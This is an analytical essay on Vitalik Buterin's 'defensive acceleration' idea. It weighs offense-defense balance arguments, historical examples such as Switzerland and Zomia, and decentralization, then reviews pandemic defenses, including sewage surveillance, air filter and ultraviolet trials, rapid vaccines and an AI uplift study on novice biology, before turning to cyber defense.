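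Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, model two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage, because attacking is difficult and a modest army is enough to deter it. This supports Buterin's goal. But the states do worst when offense has an intermediate advantage, because they must arm heavily to keep the peace and any war is large. When offense has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and cheaper. If offense starts with a very large advantage, a moderate improvement in defense could therefore make things worse before a larger one made them better.

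This is a serious warning about rival armies, but it doesn't carry over well to pandemics. The dangerous case for d/acc is a virus that is easy to make and kills millions, and the ease of making it would not limit the outbreak. Partial defenses also help more directly here, because clean air in one building protects the people inside even if the building next door has none.

The historical record does not settle the matter either. Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer, argued that the balance between offense and defense rarely changes, because a chart of deaths in conflict over several centuries shows no clear long-run trend. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, objected that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. A year with few deaths might mean that attacks were difficult or that leaders feared retaliation. Scholars even disagree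 about whether an advantage for offense makes war more or less likely. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite an argument by the political scientist James Fearon that an advantage for offense on land may make the outcome of a war less predictable, so that cautious leaders avoid starting one.

The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* attacks d/acc more directly. It criticizes "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that inventing defensive technology is the main way to become safe. It argues that there is no single offense-defense balance for such technology to shift, because each pair of rivals has its own, which can depend on who attacks and what they want to take.

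To show this, the essay describes three imaginary countries. Countryland would have to spend three times as much to attack Nationplace as Nationplace would need to defend itself, but Nationplace could attack Countryland for a sixth of what Countryland would need for its own defense. Multiplying the two ratios gives 3 × 1/6, or 1/2. Because the result is below one, both countries have more to gain from investing in attack than in defense.

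Countryland then builds huge walls along its borders, which raises the second ratio from 1/6 to 1 and the product to 3. Both countries are now better off defending. But a third country, Stateground, has biological weapons, which it had never used against Countryland for fear that the disease might spread back to its own people. The walls remove that fear, so a purely defensive project makes a biological attack more likely.

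The numbers are invented, so they show only that this could happen, but the worry has a real precedent. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses, largely because a country with good defenses might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to overcome them. The Course Correct concludes that peace between states comes mainly from statecraft.

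The essay grants that the problem is smaller when everyone knows who the defender is, as with a lone terrorist who wants to start a plague. Natural diseases and ordinary criminals are similar cases. An air filter in a school doesn't frighten neighboring countries or help with an attack. The claim that easier defense makes the world safer is strongest for tools like this and weakest for equipment that one military power buys to use against another.

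### Mountains, castles and freedom

Buterin's best-known example of freedom behind good defenses is Switzerland. Its cantons (provinces) hold a great deal of power, referendums settle major questions, and many residents can't name the president. Buterin thinks excellent political strategy and the mountains were the two major reasons such a country could survive. He told 80,000 Hours that the mountains protected it even when Nazi Germany and its allies surrounded it.

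His second example, Zomia, comes from *The Art of Not Being Governed* by the anthropologist James C. Scott. Scott argued that many people in the highlands of Southeast Asia were descended from people who had fled the valley kingdoms to escape taxes, forced labor and conscription. Armies and tax collectors found it too hard to follow them into the hills.

As a contrast, Buterin points to the Eurasian steppe, where a mounted army could strike almost anywhere across open grassland. He thinks this taught people that they had to conquer or be conquered. He also draws on the historian Sarah Paine, who distinguishes maritime powers, which are protected by water and interested in trade, from continental powers, which worry about their land borders. He concludes that people do best where voluntary trade is easy and invasion is difficult.

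Buterin's examples are suggestive, but he chose them because they fit. Switzerland's mountains did not stop a French army from taking Bern in 1798 and imposing a centralized republic. In the Second World War, the Swiss army planned to retreat to the Alps if Germany invaded, which would have left most of the population undefended in the lowlands. Historians also cite Switzerland's value to Germany as a trading partner and banker as a reason Germany did not invade. Nobody conquered the island country of Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, yet its rulers barred most foreign contact for more than two centuries and kept a strict social hierarchy.

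In Zomia, cause and effect are hard to separate. If people moved to the hills to escape rulers, the terrain preserved a preference for freedom that they already had. The terrain did not make everyone free, since some hill peoples captured slaves. Scott's account ends around the middle of the twentieth century, when roads, aircraft and radio allowed governments to reach the highlands. This supports Buterin, because people there lost much of their independence once technology made the hills easier to enter.

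Medieval castles are the most awkward case for the idea that defensive technology makes people freer. With thick walls and a store of food, a small garrison could hold out against a much larger force, including the king's army. But the castle also protected its lord from the peasants who owed him labor and rent. Cannons that could break down the walls later helped kings bring the lords under control, though the kings did not always rule better than the lords had.

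In 2025 Buterin wrote that he wanted defense like that of Switzerland and Zomia, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism." The remark shows that his claim needs another condition, about who owns the defenses. *Zomias Everywhere*, an essay from the Center for a Stateless Society, an anarchist think tank, helps to supply it. It follows the anarchist writer Peter Kropotkin in treating medieval towns, and Switzerland itself, as places where runaway serfs gathered because governing them there cost too much. The towns defended themselves against the lords with walls much like those of the lords' castles, but the town walls belonged to the people who needed protection.

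Easy defense makes people freer when ordinary people can afford and control it. A household can own a solar panel or a water filter, and anyone with a phone can encrypt a message. A missile shield protects a whole country, but it also protects the government from foreign pressure, whether or not that government treats its people well. Secure software can protect citizens, but it can also help a police state keep its informants' names from leaking. d/acc's answer is decentralization, but that limits the claim about freedom to defenses that people can build and run without a central authority.

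Buterin's other argument for freedom does not depend on geography and is probably stronger. People find it much harder to agree on punishments than on rewards. He learned this from Gitcoin's donation rounds, which use a matching fund to give extra money to projects with many supporters. After Twitter influencers received some of the largest sums, he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's share, and many people hated the idea. Buterin saw their reaction as a small example of a general problem that often leads even democratic organizations to leave decisions about punishment to a central board.

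Good defenses reduce the number of such decisions. If computers are secure, governments have less need to violate people's privacy to find hackers. If people can block unwelcome messages, they have less reason to fight over what a platform should ban. If vaccines arrive quickly, officials have less reason to pursue individuals for spreading a disease. This works in a flat country as well as a mountainous one. It has limits, because protection can also be a burden, and Buterin says nobody wants a world where everyone has to wear body armor. That is a reason to favor defenses people hardly notice, such as clean air in a building, over those that require constant vigilance.

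### Whether people can steer technology

Buterin argues that people can choose the direction of technology. His evidence includes the recovery of the ozone layer, the falling price of solar power and cleaner city air, all of which he credits to deliberate effort. London's air pollution was worse in the late nineteenth century than during the Great Smog of 1952, and the air then improved over decades. Buterin saw a faster change himself in China, where the smog in 2014 was bad enough to shorten lives by an estimated five years or more. By 2020, the air there often seemed as clean as in many Western cities.

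Buterin is right that none of this was inevitable, but the cases support different policies. The treaty that saved the ozone layer restricted harmful chemicals, and governments reduced smog largely by limiting what people could burn. Only with solar power did people succeed mainly by speeding up the better technology, as d/acc proposes, and that took decades of public money. Together, the cases suggest that steering technology works best when governments promote a good technology and restrain a bad one at the same time.

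d/acc does not need to keep defenses permanently ahead of every danger. It needs them to arrive first. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe where the time for this might come from in AI. Better chips and algorithms steadily reduce the cost of reaching a given level of ability. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to recognize images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test, and by 2021 it cost about $5. A dangerous ability that only the richest developers can afford today will therefore reach many more people later.

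But the same improvements let the richest developers extend their lead, so they usually discover new abilities first. Pilz and colleagues suggest that these developers could use the time before others catch up to build defenses, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They warn that this may not be enough in fields such as biotechnology, where an attacker might win even against a defender with a better model. The length of the lead also matters a great deal. Solar power took decades to become cheap, while the price of that image program fell by more than 99 percent in four years.

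### Building defenses without a central authority

The plan Pilz and colleagues describe is a problem for Buterin because it depends on the largest AI companies. These companies would find the dangers first, decide whom to warn and choose when to release the protective tools. The defenses could still reach everyone eventually, but a few organizations would have great power in the meantime.

Defense can also concentrate power by accident. Email began as an open system in which anyone could run a server. As spam became a serious problem, large providers learned to filter it, partly by distrusting messages from servers they didn't know. This protects users from spam but makes things harder for people who want to run their own servers. Buterin complains that it is now very hard to start an email service and that a few companies dominate.

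The LessWrong reply to Buterin that raised the problem of who makes solar panels argues more generally that a large group can build anything a small group can, as well as things the small group can't. If so, technological progress may always favor the large group, however carefully people choose what to develop.

The premise of the argument about large groups is correct, but the conclusion does not follow for defense. A defender only needs to make an attack fail or take more resources than it is worth, not match everything the attacker can build. Encryption is the clearest example. An ordinary phone can encrypt a message in a fraction of a second, and a government with thousands of times as much computing power still can't break a good cipher by trying every key, though it can hack the phone or arrest its owner. The argument is weakest where defenders have a mathematical advantage, and stronger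 where both sides compete with factories, money or soldiers.

Buterin's own experience suggests that decentralization is possible but takes constant work. Ethereum's network runs on several competing programs, so a fault in one will not bring down the whole system. One of them, Prysm, once ran more than 70 percent of the network, but its share dropped below 45 percent after a campaign within the community. Buterin stresses that market forces alone did not cause this drop. The people who run the network had a common interest and could see the figures, which made the campaign easier than it would be for medicines or electricity.

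There is good evidence that people can build some defenses without a central authority, but not that they can build all the important ones that way. The email case shows that a defense can start decentralized and become centralized later. Someone choosing what to support needs to ask who can use a technology now and who will operate it after it becomes popular.

### If one attack is enough

Some critics accept most of Buterin's values but think that attack may be inherently easier than defense. Bostrom makes the strongest version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it.

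Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one at home from glass, metal and a battery. Even if only one person in ten million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 800 people today. He hypothesizes that if technology continues to develop, people will at some point gain abilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless the world greatly improves its capacity for preventive policing and global governance. He thinks nobody should be confident that such an invention is impossible, though he doesn't claim to know that one is possible.

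The possibility of a black ball with no feasible defense threatens d/acc more than any dispute about ambiguous technologies. If such a technology exists, speeding up defensive work will not help, and Buterin's objection to central control will rule out the remaining protection. The objection still has force, since a body powerful enough to watch everyone could itself become a catastrophe. But society would then have to choose between two terrible risks, and good engineering would not let it avoid that choice.

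*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, makes a similar case about much nearer-term technologies. The three reject the idea that giving everyone powerful AI would let defenders cancel out attackers. One person might release a pathogen long before others could produce and distribute a treatment. Operators of power grids and water systems may leave known software flaws unfixed for years because they can't interrupt service or the software's maker has gone out of business. They are like the defender in the toy model above who finds nearly every flaw but fixes only half. The three therefore want governments to keep the most dangerous AI abilities away from terrorists and criminals, much as governments control the materials for nuclear weapons.

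The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reaches a less certain conclusion. It describes criminals and state-backed groups already using AI in cyberattacks, but leaves open whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. This is hard to reconcile with confidence that AI favors offense in general, but it doesn't support confidence that AI favors defense either.

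The LessWrong reply offers a broader reason for pessimism. It has always been easier to blow something up than to keep it in order, and people have usually protected themselves by threatening to retaliate rather than by physically stopping the attack. This is true of bombs and buildings but less true of diseases, because a virus has to keep infecting new people, and defenders can end an outbreak without stopping every infection. It also doesn't fit encryption well, since encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption.

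In an 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin put to Buterin a related objection from Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for early work on digital money. Wei Dai expects AI to speed up research in every direction at once, and argues that if even one direction gives attackers an overwhelming advantage, that could be enough to destabilize the world or cause human extinction.

Buterin answered that having one field where offense dominates "isn't a failure condition", because fields where defense is strong can compensate. He said that cannons made castles obsolete, but it is not clear that warfare as a whole favors attackers more today than a thousand years ago.

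The disagreement depends on whether every field must stay safe or whether any one of several defenses can stop an attack. If survival requires ten fields to all stay safe, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all ten hold is only about 60 percent. Wei Dai fears this situation. If an attack must instead pass three independent barriers, each of which stops 80 percent of attempts, fewer than one attempt in a hundred succeeds. Buterin hopes that defenses will compensate for one another's weaknesses in this way.

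Real dangers can resemble either case. Someone who wants to cause a pandemic may need to obtain genetic material, and the virus then has to get past early detection, clean air and vaccines. A weakness in one of these defenses need not lead to a pandemic if the others work. Bostrom's homemade bomb faces no such barriers once built, and better vaccines or software would not stop it from exploding. So Buterin's answer works for many of the dangers that d/acc addresses, but it does not rule out a black ball.

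He also accepts that the transition could be dangerous even if defense wins in the end. He told 80,000 Hours that rapid advances upset old assumptions about what an attacker can get away with, and that opportunists then test the new limits. European engineers, for example, took decades to learn to build low, thick fortifications that could withstand cannon fire, and many towns and castles fell in the meantime. Buterin said he was open to the possibility that some fields would have to slow down while defenders caught up.

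## Defense against pandemics

Buterin's most detailed plan for helping defenders catch up is in biology. He expects more pandemics because cities are growing, more people fly, factory farms breed new strains of influenza, and better tools make it easier to engineer a dangerous pathogen. In 2023 he described a world in which automated systems detect a new outbreak, clean indoor air slows its spread, people use cheap tests to check whether they have caught it, and clinics almost anywhere can make a vaccine from an open-source design, all within about a month. His model is the water engineering of the nineteenth century, which protected people from cholera without requiring them to do anything.

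These steps depend on one another because outbreaks grow exponentially. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Suppose a round of infection takes five days, so a month contains six. If R is 3, one case leads to 3^6, or 729, new cases in the sixth round. If clean air halves R to 1.5, the figure is about 11. With R at 3, noticing the outbreak ten days sooner leaves a ninth as many cases to deal with.

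### Noticing an outbreak

Many viruses appear in an infected person's feces, often before the person feels ill. A laboratory that tests sewage from a treatment plant can therefore check a whole district at once, including people who never see a doctor. In the spring of 2020, Jordan Peccia and colleagues tracked the Covid virus in the sewage sludge of New Haven, Connecticut. The level in the sludge ran six to eight days ahead of officially reported test results, in large part because reporting was slow, but only one to four days ahead of hospital admissions.

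A better example is polio in London. In 2022 health officials found related polioviruses in the city's sewage over several months, which meant the virus was probably spreading. They offered a vaccine dose to every child aged one to nine before anyone in the city had developed paralysis.

A sewage test for a known virus costs a few hundred dollars at most, and one sample can represent hundreds of thousands of people. The United States has more than 1,000 sampling sites. But most of this testing looks for known viruses, and Buterin's plan has to work for new ones. To find an unfamiliar virus, a laboratory has to sequence the genetic material in the sample and search it for anything suspicious. Early in an outbreak, the new virus makes up a tiny fraction of that material, so finding it takes a lot of sequencing and costs much more than testing for a known virus.

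Buterin's other source of early warning is public information. EPIWATCH, a system led by Raina MacIntyre at the University of New South Wales, uses AI to scan news reports and other open sources in dozens of languages for signs of unusual illness. In a related study, MacIntyre and colleagues applied automated monitoring to old tweets from West Africa and got an alert dated December 2013, three months before the Ebola epidemic was officially announced. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew there was an epidemic to find. A live system also has to avoid raising the alarm over every cluster of fevers, and it can detect little where people are offline or the government censors the news.

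### Cleaning the air

Respiratory viruses spread partly through tiny exhaled particles that can float for hours. Ventilation replaces the indoor air, filters trap the particles, and ultraviolet light inactivates the viruses inside them. Engineers compare the three methods in air changes per hour, where one air change is an amount of clean air equal to the room's volume.

If the air is well mixed, the concentration of virus is inversely proportional to the number of air changes per hour, so going from three to six halves it. The risk of infection falls by a smaller proportion when exposure is heavy. In the standard Wells-Riley model, a person who inhales a dose *d* becomes infected with probability 1 − e^(−*d*). Halving a dose of 0.2 reduces the risk from 18 percent to about 10, but halving a dose of 3 reduces it only from 95 percent to 78. Clean air should therefore reduce risk proportionally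 more for someone who spends an hour in a shop than for someone who shares a room with a sick person all day.

Air filters remove particles, but it has been much harder to show that they prevent infections. Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026), in *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, randomly assigned 91 English care homes either to receive portable HEPA filters, which trap nearly all fine particles, or to carry on as usual. Residents with filters in their bedrooms and shared rooms averaged 0.99 respiratory infections per winter, compared with 1.04 for the others. After adjustment, this is an 8 percent reduction, with an uncertainty range from 36 percent fewer infections to 33 percent more. The trial makes it unlikely that such filters halve infections in care homes, but a reduction of a quarter remains possible.

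The filters may have cleaned too little air. Each bedroom unit ran on its quietest setting to avoid noise and drafts, and supplied 60 cubic meters an hour, enough to change the air in a 30-cubic-meter room twice an hour. Residents can also catch an infection by touch or from a carer leaning over them, and a filter in the corner does little to prevent either. *Air Purifiers and Acute Respiratory Infections in Residential Aged Care* describes a smaller Australian trial, in which 25 percent of residents caught an infection with a bedroom purifier and 34 percent without one. The trial had only 135 residents, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

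The most favorable result comes from primary schools in Milan. Bonan, Granella and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Air Purifiers in Schools*, placed 42 purifiers in randomly chosen classrooms and found 17 percent fewer absences, or about two days per pupil per year. Each absence avoided cost about €6.90, and they estimate that the benefits were at least nine times the costs. However, the improvement came mainly in fall and spring, while respiratory viruses peak in winter. The study did not measure infections directly, and Milan has some of the dirtiest air in Europe, so the purifiers may have helped mostly by removing pollution. That would still be a good reason to buy them, but it would not be strong evidence that they help in a pandemic.

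In *Air Purifier Intervention for Respiratory Viral Exposure in Elementary Schools*, Sun, Haghnazari and colleagues (2025) tested air from 200 American classrooms for viruses. Some rooms had working purifiers and others had sham ones. At least one virus turned up in 98.5 percent of the samples. A typical room had 3.3 air changes an hour, and its four purifiers added about 2.9, which should cut the concentration of well-mixed particles by nearly half. Rooms with working purifiers had about one fewer type of virus on average. The odds of heavy viral exposure also appeared to halve, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could be anything from a large reduction to a large increase.

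Ultraviolet light can provide the equivalent of many more air changes without the noise. Conventional germicidal lamps can injure eyes and skin, so installers enclose them or aim them at the air above people's heads. Far-UVC has a shorter wavelength, usually 222 nanometers, and barely penetrates the outer layers of the skin and eye, so it can shine directly into an occupied room. In an experiment with airborne bacteria, far-UVC was equivalent to 35 to 184 air changes an hour, depending on its intensity. Even the lower figure would cut the concentration in one of those American classrooms by about 91 percent.

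The only trial of far-UVC in care homes so far had a striking result that is hard to trust, because the home with lamps in more rooms appeared to benefit less. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten Danish homes without lamps, one with lamps in its shared rooms, and one with lamps in both shared rooms and bedrooms. Infections that needed hospital treatment were 88 percent lower in the home with lamps only in shared rooms, but 31 percent lower in the home that also had them in bedrooms, a difference that was not statistically significant.

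Kristensen and colleagues suspect that bias or chance explains the result. They did not assign the homes at random, and the home with the best result also cleaned its shared rooms every day, more often than most of the others. The infection count included urinary infections, which cleaner air is unlikely to prevent. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the lamps.

A randomized trial of conventional ultraviolet light gave a more modest result. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, switched devices on and off in the shared spaces of four Australian homes over 110 weeks. Infections were 9 percent lower with the light on, but the difference was not statistically significant. An analysis of the trend over the whole period found a significant reduction of 12 percent, but it is weaker evidence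 because the researchers added it after extending the trial.

Better evidence may come from France. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a trial of 848 devices in 12 nursing homes over two winters, ending in April 2026. Some of the devices contain a filter that blocks the ultraviolet light, but they all look alike, so staff and residents can't tell whether theirs is working.

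None of these trials shows what would happen if a whole city cleaned its air. Staff and visitors bring infections into a care home from buildings without filters or lamps. If the air in those buildings were cleaned too, fewer people would arrive infected, and the benefit would multiply with each round of infection. *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped*, which summarizes a review by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, estimates that germicidal light can reduce airborne spread by 30 to 75 percent. The upper part of that range is far above any reduction the randomized trials have found in care homes.

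### Testing people and air

Rapid home tests for Covid cost a few dollars or less, but they miss many infections. A 2022 review by Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, found that rapid tests detected about 73 percent of infections in people with symptoms and 55 percent in people without them. Molecular tests are more sensitive because they copy the virus's genetic material many times before detecting it, but they usually need more expensive equipment.

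Buterin also imagines a pocket device that detects a virus in a single breath or in the air of a room. In 2023 researchers at Washington University in St. Louis described a larger machine, about a foot wide, that detects the Covid virus in air within five minutes. It draws in about 1,000 liters of air a minute and had a sensitivity of 77 to 83 percent in laboratory experiments.

In Buterin's essay, owners prepare their testers for a new virus by downloading a software update. That would not be enough for the St. Louis machine, which recognizes the Covid virus with a small antibody that binds to one of its proteins. A new virus would require a new antibody, which someone would have to manufacture and deliver. A software update alone would work only if the device could recognize viruses in general, for example by reading their genetic sequences. Nobody yet sells a pocket device that can do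 this from room air.

### A vaccine within a month

The Covid vaccines show that a one-month schedule is realistic for designing an mRNA vaccine and making a first trial batch. Moderna, an American maker of mRNA vaccines, settled on a design on January 13, 2020, and had finished its first batch for human trials by February 7. The vaccine consists of genetic instructions that cause the body to make a harmless piece of the virus, so adapting it to a new virus mostly means changing the instructions. But US regulators did not authorize it until December 18. Most of the time in between went into testing its safety and effectiveness and producing it in quantity.

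To deliver a vaccine within a month, its makers would have to do most of the testing before the pandemic. They could test a prototype for each major family of viruses in advance, then change only the part that must match the new strain, much as manufacturers update flu vaccines every year without repeating large trials. CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, hopes to use this approach to have vaccines ready for authorization within 100 days. Buterin's target is about a third of that. Meeting it is conceivable for a close relative of a familiar virus, but would be reckless for an unfamiliar type of virus if it meant giving healthy people an untested vaccine.

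Buterin also wants people to be able to make vaccines locally and check the designs for themselves. The purest example is RaDVaC (Rapid Deployment Vaccine Collaborative), a group of scientists who published a design for a Covid vaccine in 2020 and took it themselves. The vaccine is a nasal spray containing short pieces of viral protein, and others may freely copy and modify the design. RaDVaC showed that a small group can design and share a candidate vaccine within months of a new virus appearing, but nobody has run a trial large enough to find out whether the candidate prevents disease.

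PopVax, a company in Hyderabad, India, takes a more conventional approach. It develops mRNA vaccines that it hopes will be cheap enough for poorer countries. In 2020 the US government agreed to pay $19.50 a dose for Pfizer's mRNA vaccine, a price that would be a heavy expense for many countries. PopVax announced in 2024 that a US government institute would run the first human trial of its Covid vaccine.

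Both projects received money from Balvi, a fund Buterin set up. Open designs help, but a factory also needs pure ingredients, trained staff and reliable quality checks. In early 2022 Afrigen, a South African company, used public information to make a vaccine modeled on Moderna's. This was impressive, but Afrigen made only a small laboratory batch, far less than a country would need.

Political support has also weakened. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

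### The outbreak of 2042

Buterin's 2025 essay opens with an imagined pandemic in 2042 that a combination of defenses ends in two months. The new virus might have been five times worse than Covid if it had appeared twenty years earlier, but filters and ventilation now clean most indoor air. When an air tester beeps, 60 percent of people put on a mask, and they stay home if they test positive.

Whether this could happen depends on how far clean air has already reduced R. Suppose first that people mix evenly and that the precautions work perfectly, so the 60 percent who comply neither catch the virus nor pass it on. Only the other 40 percent can catch it, so each infected person infects 0.4 × R people instead of R. The outbreak shrinks if 0.4 × R is less than 1, which means clean air must already have brought R below 2.5.

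Real precautions are imperfect. Suppose they reduce a complier's chance of catching the virus by a fraction *e*, and the chance of passing it on by the same fraction. A complier adds to the spread only by doing both, so the reproduction number becomes

R × [0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − *e*)²].

If the precautions reduce only one of the two chances, it becomes R × (1 − 0.6*e*). The table shows how low R must be without precautions for 60 percent compliance to end the outbreak.

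| Effectiveness of precautions (*e*) | Limit on R if they reduce both catching and spreading | Limit on R if they reduce only one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Precautions that are 80 percent effective against both catching and spreading the infection are nearly as good as perfect ones, because the main problem is people who don't comply. If the precautions were only 50 percent effective, an outbreak with an R of 2.5 would keep growing, with each case leading to about 1.4 more. Effectiveness could easily be nearer 50 percent than 80 if rapid tests miss almost half of infections without symptoms and people put on masks only after a beep.

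People don't mix evenly either. Those who refuse to wear masks may share homes, workplaces and churches with others who refuse. If half of everyone's contacts are with people who behave as they do and the other half are random, then even with perfect precautions R has to be below about 1.4 to stop the spread. If the two groups never meet, other people's compliance doesn't protect those who refuse, and clean air alone has to bring R below 1.

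Reducing R to just below 1 would not end a large outbreak in two months, or about 12 rounds of infection at five days each. Over that time, 10,000 new cases per round would fall only to about 2,800 if each case led to 0.9 more, but to two or three if each led to 0.5 more. If precautions worked perfectly and people mixed evenly, clean air would still have to reduce R to 1.25 to achieve the faster decline.

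The difficulty of doing that depends on the virus. Early Covid had an R of roughly 3. For a similar virus, clean air would have to cut transmission by 17 percent to bring R down to 2.5, or by 58 percent to bring it down to 1.25. Both cuts are achievable if the Founders Pledge estimate is right, though the larger one is much greater than the average effects in the randomized trials. Buterin doesn't say whether "five times worse" means deadlier or more contagious. If it means an R of 15, about as contagious as measles, clean air would have to cut transmission by 83 percent to bring R down to 2.5.

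The scene is therefore plausible for a virus about as contagious as early Covid, if most buildings have much cleaner air than they do now and the precautions work well. For a much more contagious virus, clean air and masks would probably slow the outbreak but not stop it, and stopping it would require the vaccine. Slowing it could still save many lives by keeping hospitals from filling up before the vaccine arrives.

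### Engineered pathogens

A deliberate attack could make every step harder. A natural outbreak usually starts in one place, but an attacker could release a pathogen in several cities at once, leaving less time to detect it and make a vaccine. The biologist Kevin Esvelt argued in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that vaccines would probably arrive too late to stop such an attack. He also warned of a slower threat, a pathogen that spreads widely before it makes people seriously ill. News monitoring would be of little use because there would be no unusual illness to report, but sequencing sewage might still find the pathogen.

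This objection strengthens the case for clean air, because a filter, unlike a vaccine, traps particles whatever virus they carry. A building with good air also protects people before anyone knows an attack has occurred. But clean air does little against diseases that spread by touch, sex, food or insects.

Buterin's plan also focuses on what happens after a pathogen is released. Companies that make DNA to order can help earlier by checking their customers and refusing to supply dangerous sequences. This fits awkwardly with d/acc because it gives a fairly small number of companies the power to refuse orders. It is still a much milder form of control than watching everyone, and it would be odd to leave it out of a serious defense.

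AI might increase the number of people capable of an attack by giving beginners expert help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together modeled the production of a virus. One randomly chosen group could use the internet but not AI. The other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

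Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The result is less reassuring than it sounds because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps. A pooled analysis that the researchers added afterward suggests that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

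The trial had other limits, which could make the risk look either larger or smaller than it is. It supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants practice the stages separately, so even those who finished had not shown that they could carry out a whole project. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and the models of mid-2025 are far behind those of late 2026. The trial is good evidence that AI had not turned most beginners into competent virologists by the summer of 2025, but it provides little evidence about skilled people or current models.

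The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several AI companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons.

### Filters and lamps in millions of buildings

Clean indoor air protects a population only if many buildings have it, and the United States alone has nearly six million commercial buildings as well as its homes. Hay and colleagues calculated what portable filters would cost in England's care homes. A unit costs about £240, plus £27 a year for electricity and £62 a year for replacement filters. With 15 units in each care home, the first five years would cost about £10,275 per care home, or £154 million for all 15,000.

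That is about £60 a year for each resident of a home with 35 people, which seems cheap. But if the filters prevent 8 percent of infections, each infection avoided costs roughly £700, and the trial's results are also consistent with no effect. Hay and colleagues understandably advise care homes not to buy them yet. Their calculation covers ordinary winters, however, and leaves out the value of having the filters in place when a pandemic begins. A government might reasonably pay for that as insurance, but a care home with a tight budget has little reason to.

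The cost of far-UVC is less settled. A lamp costs from several hundred dollars to a few thousand, and the Danish researchers used five in a shared room of 78 square meters. The Founders Pledge review says far-UVC is probably safe but calls for more research on its effects on the eyes and on the ozone the lamps produce. It advises donors not to favor one wavelength, since conventional ultraviolet light is cheaper and has a longer record. It also warns that installing the lamps before the public trusts them could provoke a backlash.

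Uncertainty about the rules slows adoption too. *Exploring far-UVC*, a summary of a report by the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity, points out that no single regulator is responsible for the technology, so companies hesitate to pay for the expensive trials that cautious hospitals and schools want. *Class-ACT* (Noakes, Burridge and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in a British study that set out to compare filters and ultraviolet light in 30 primary schools. It reports that the filters reduced particles in the air by 48 percent, but that the researchers had to drop the ultraviolet part because there was too little guidance on using such devices in schools.

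Owners can start with buildings where cleaner air is useful even without a pandemic. *Ventilation and filtration strategies to reduce respiratory infections in schools*, a 2026 review, recommends filters as a complement to ventilation, especially where cold weather or polluted outdoor air makes it hard to open windows. If fewer absences or less pollution justify the expense, a school gets pandemic protection at no extra cost.

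Hospitals have the most obvious need, but even there adoption is early. In October 2026 CHAIR, a Canadian infection-control coalition, announced plans to test ultraviolet devices throughout hospital buildings (*Canadian Hospitals Prepare to Test the Final Step in Engineered Infection Prevention*, 2026). The devices use conventional ultraviolet light to disinfect the air near the ceiling. So far the coalition has signed letters of intent with health authorities in Winnipeg and British Columbia.

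## Cyber defense and cryptography

Buterin would like computers to protect their users without any effort on their part, as clean air protects the people in a building. In 2023 he agreed with security professionals that computer security was in a terrible state, but he found some hope in cryptocurrency. Anyone able to hack into users' wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars, yet most of that money had stayed with its owners for over a decade. This shows that determined attackers don't always win. But many of the owners had unusual skill and a strong reason to be careful, and the attackers were human, so the same may not hold for ordinary users or against AI attackers.

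### Containing a break-in

Several of the tools Buterin promotes are designed to limit the damage when something goes wrong. One is the sandbox, which restricts a program to the files and devices that the system allows it to use. This protects against malicious programs and against legitimate ones that an attacker has taken over. Buterin's main example is the web browser. Many desktop programs, including Adobe Photoshop, have moved there, and a web page can't search through a computer's files as an installed program often can. A sandbox doesn't protect data outside it, so someone who keeps twenty years of email in one online account can still lose it all to a thief who gets in.

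Hardened operating systems apply the same caution to the whole machine. Qubes OS divides a desktop computer into several virtual ones. A user can open a suspicious attachment in one and do her banking in another, so malicious code in the attachment has no easy route to the bank account. In 2023, Buterin called GrapheneOS, a hardened system for phones, very usable and found Qubes somewhat less so. Usability matters because most people won't put up with much inconvenience for security.

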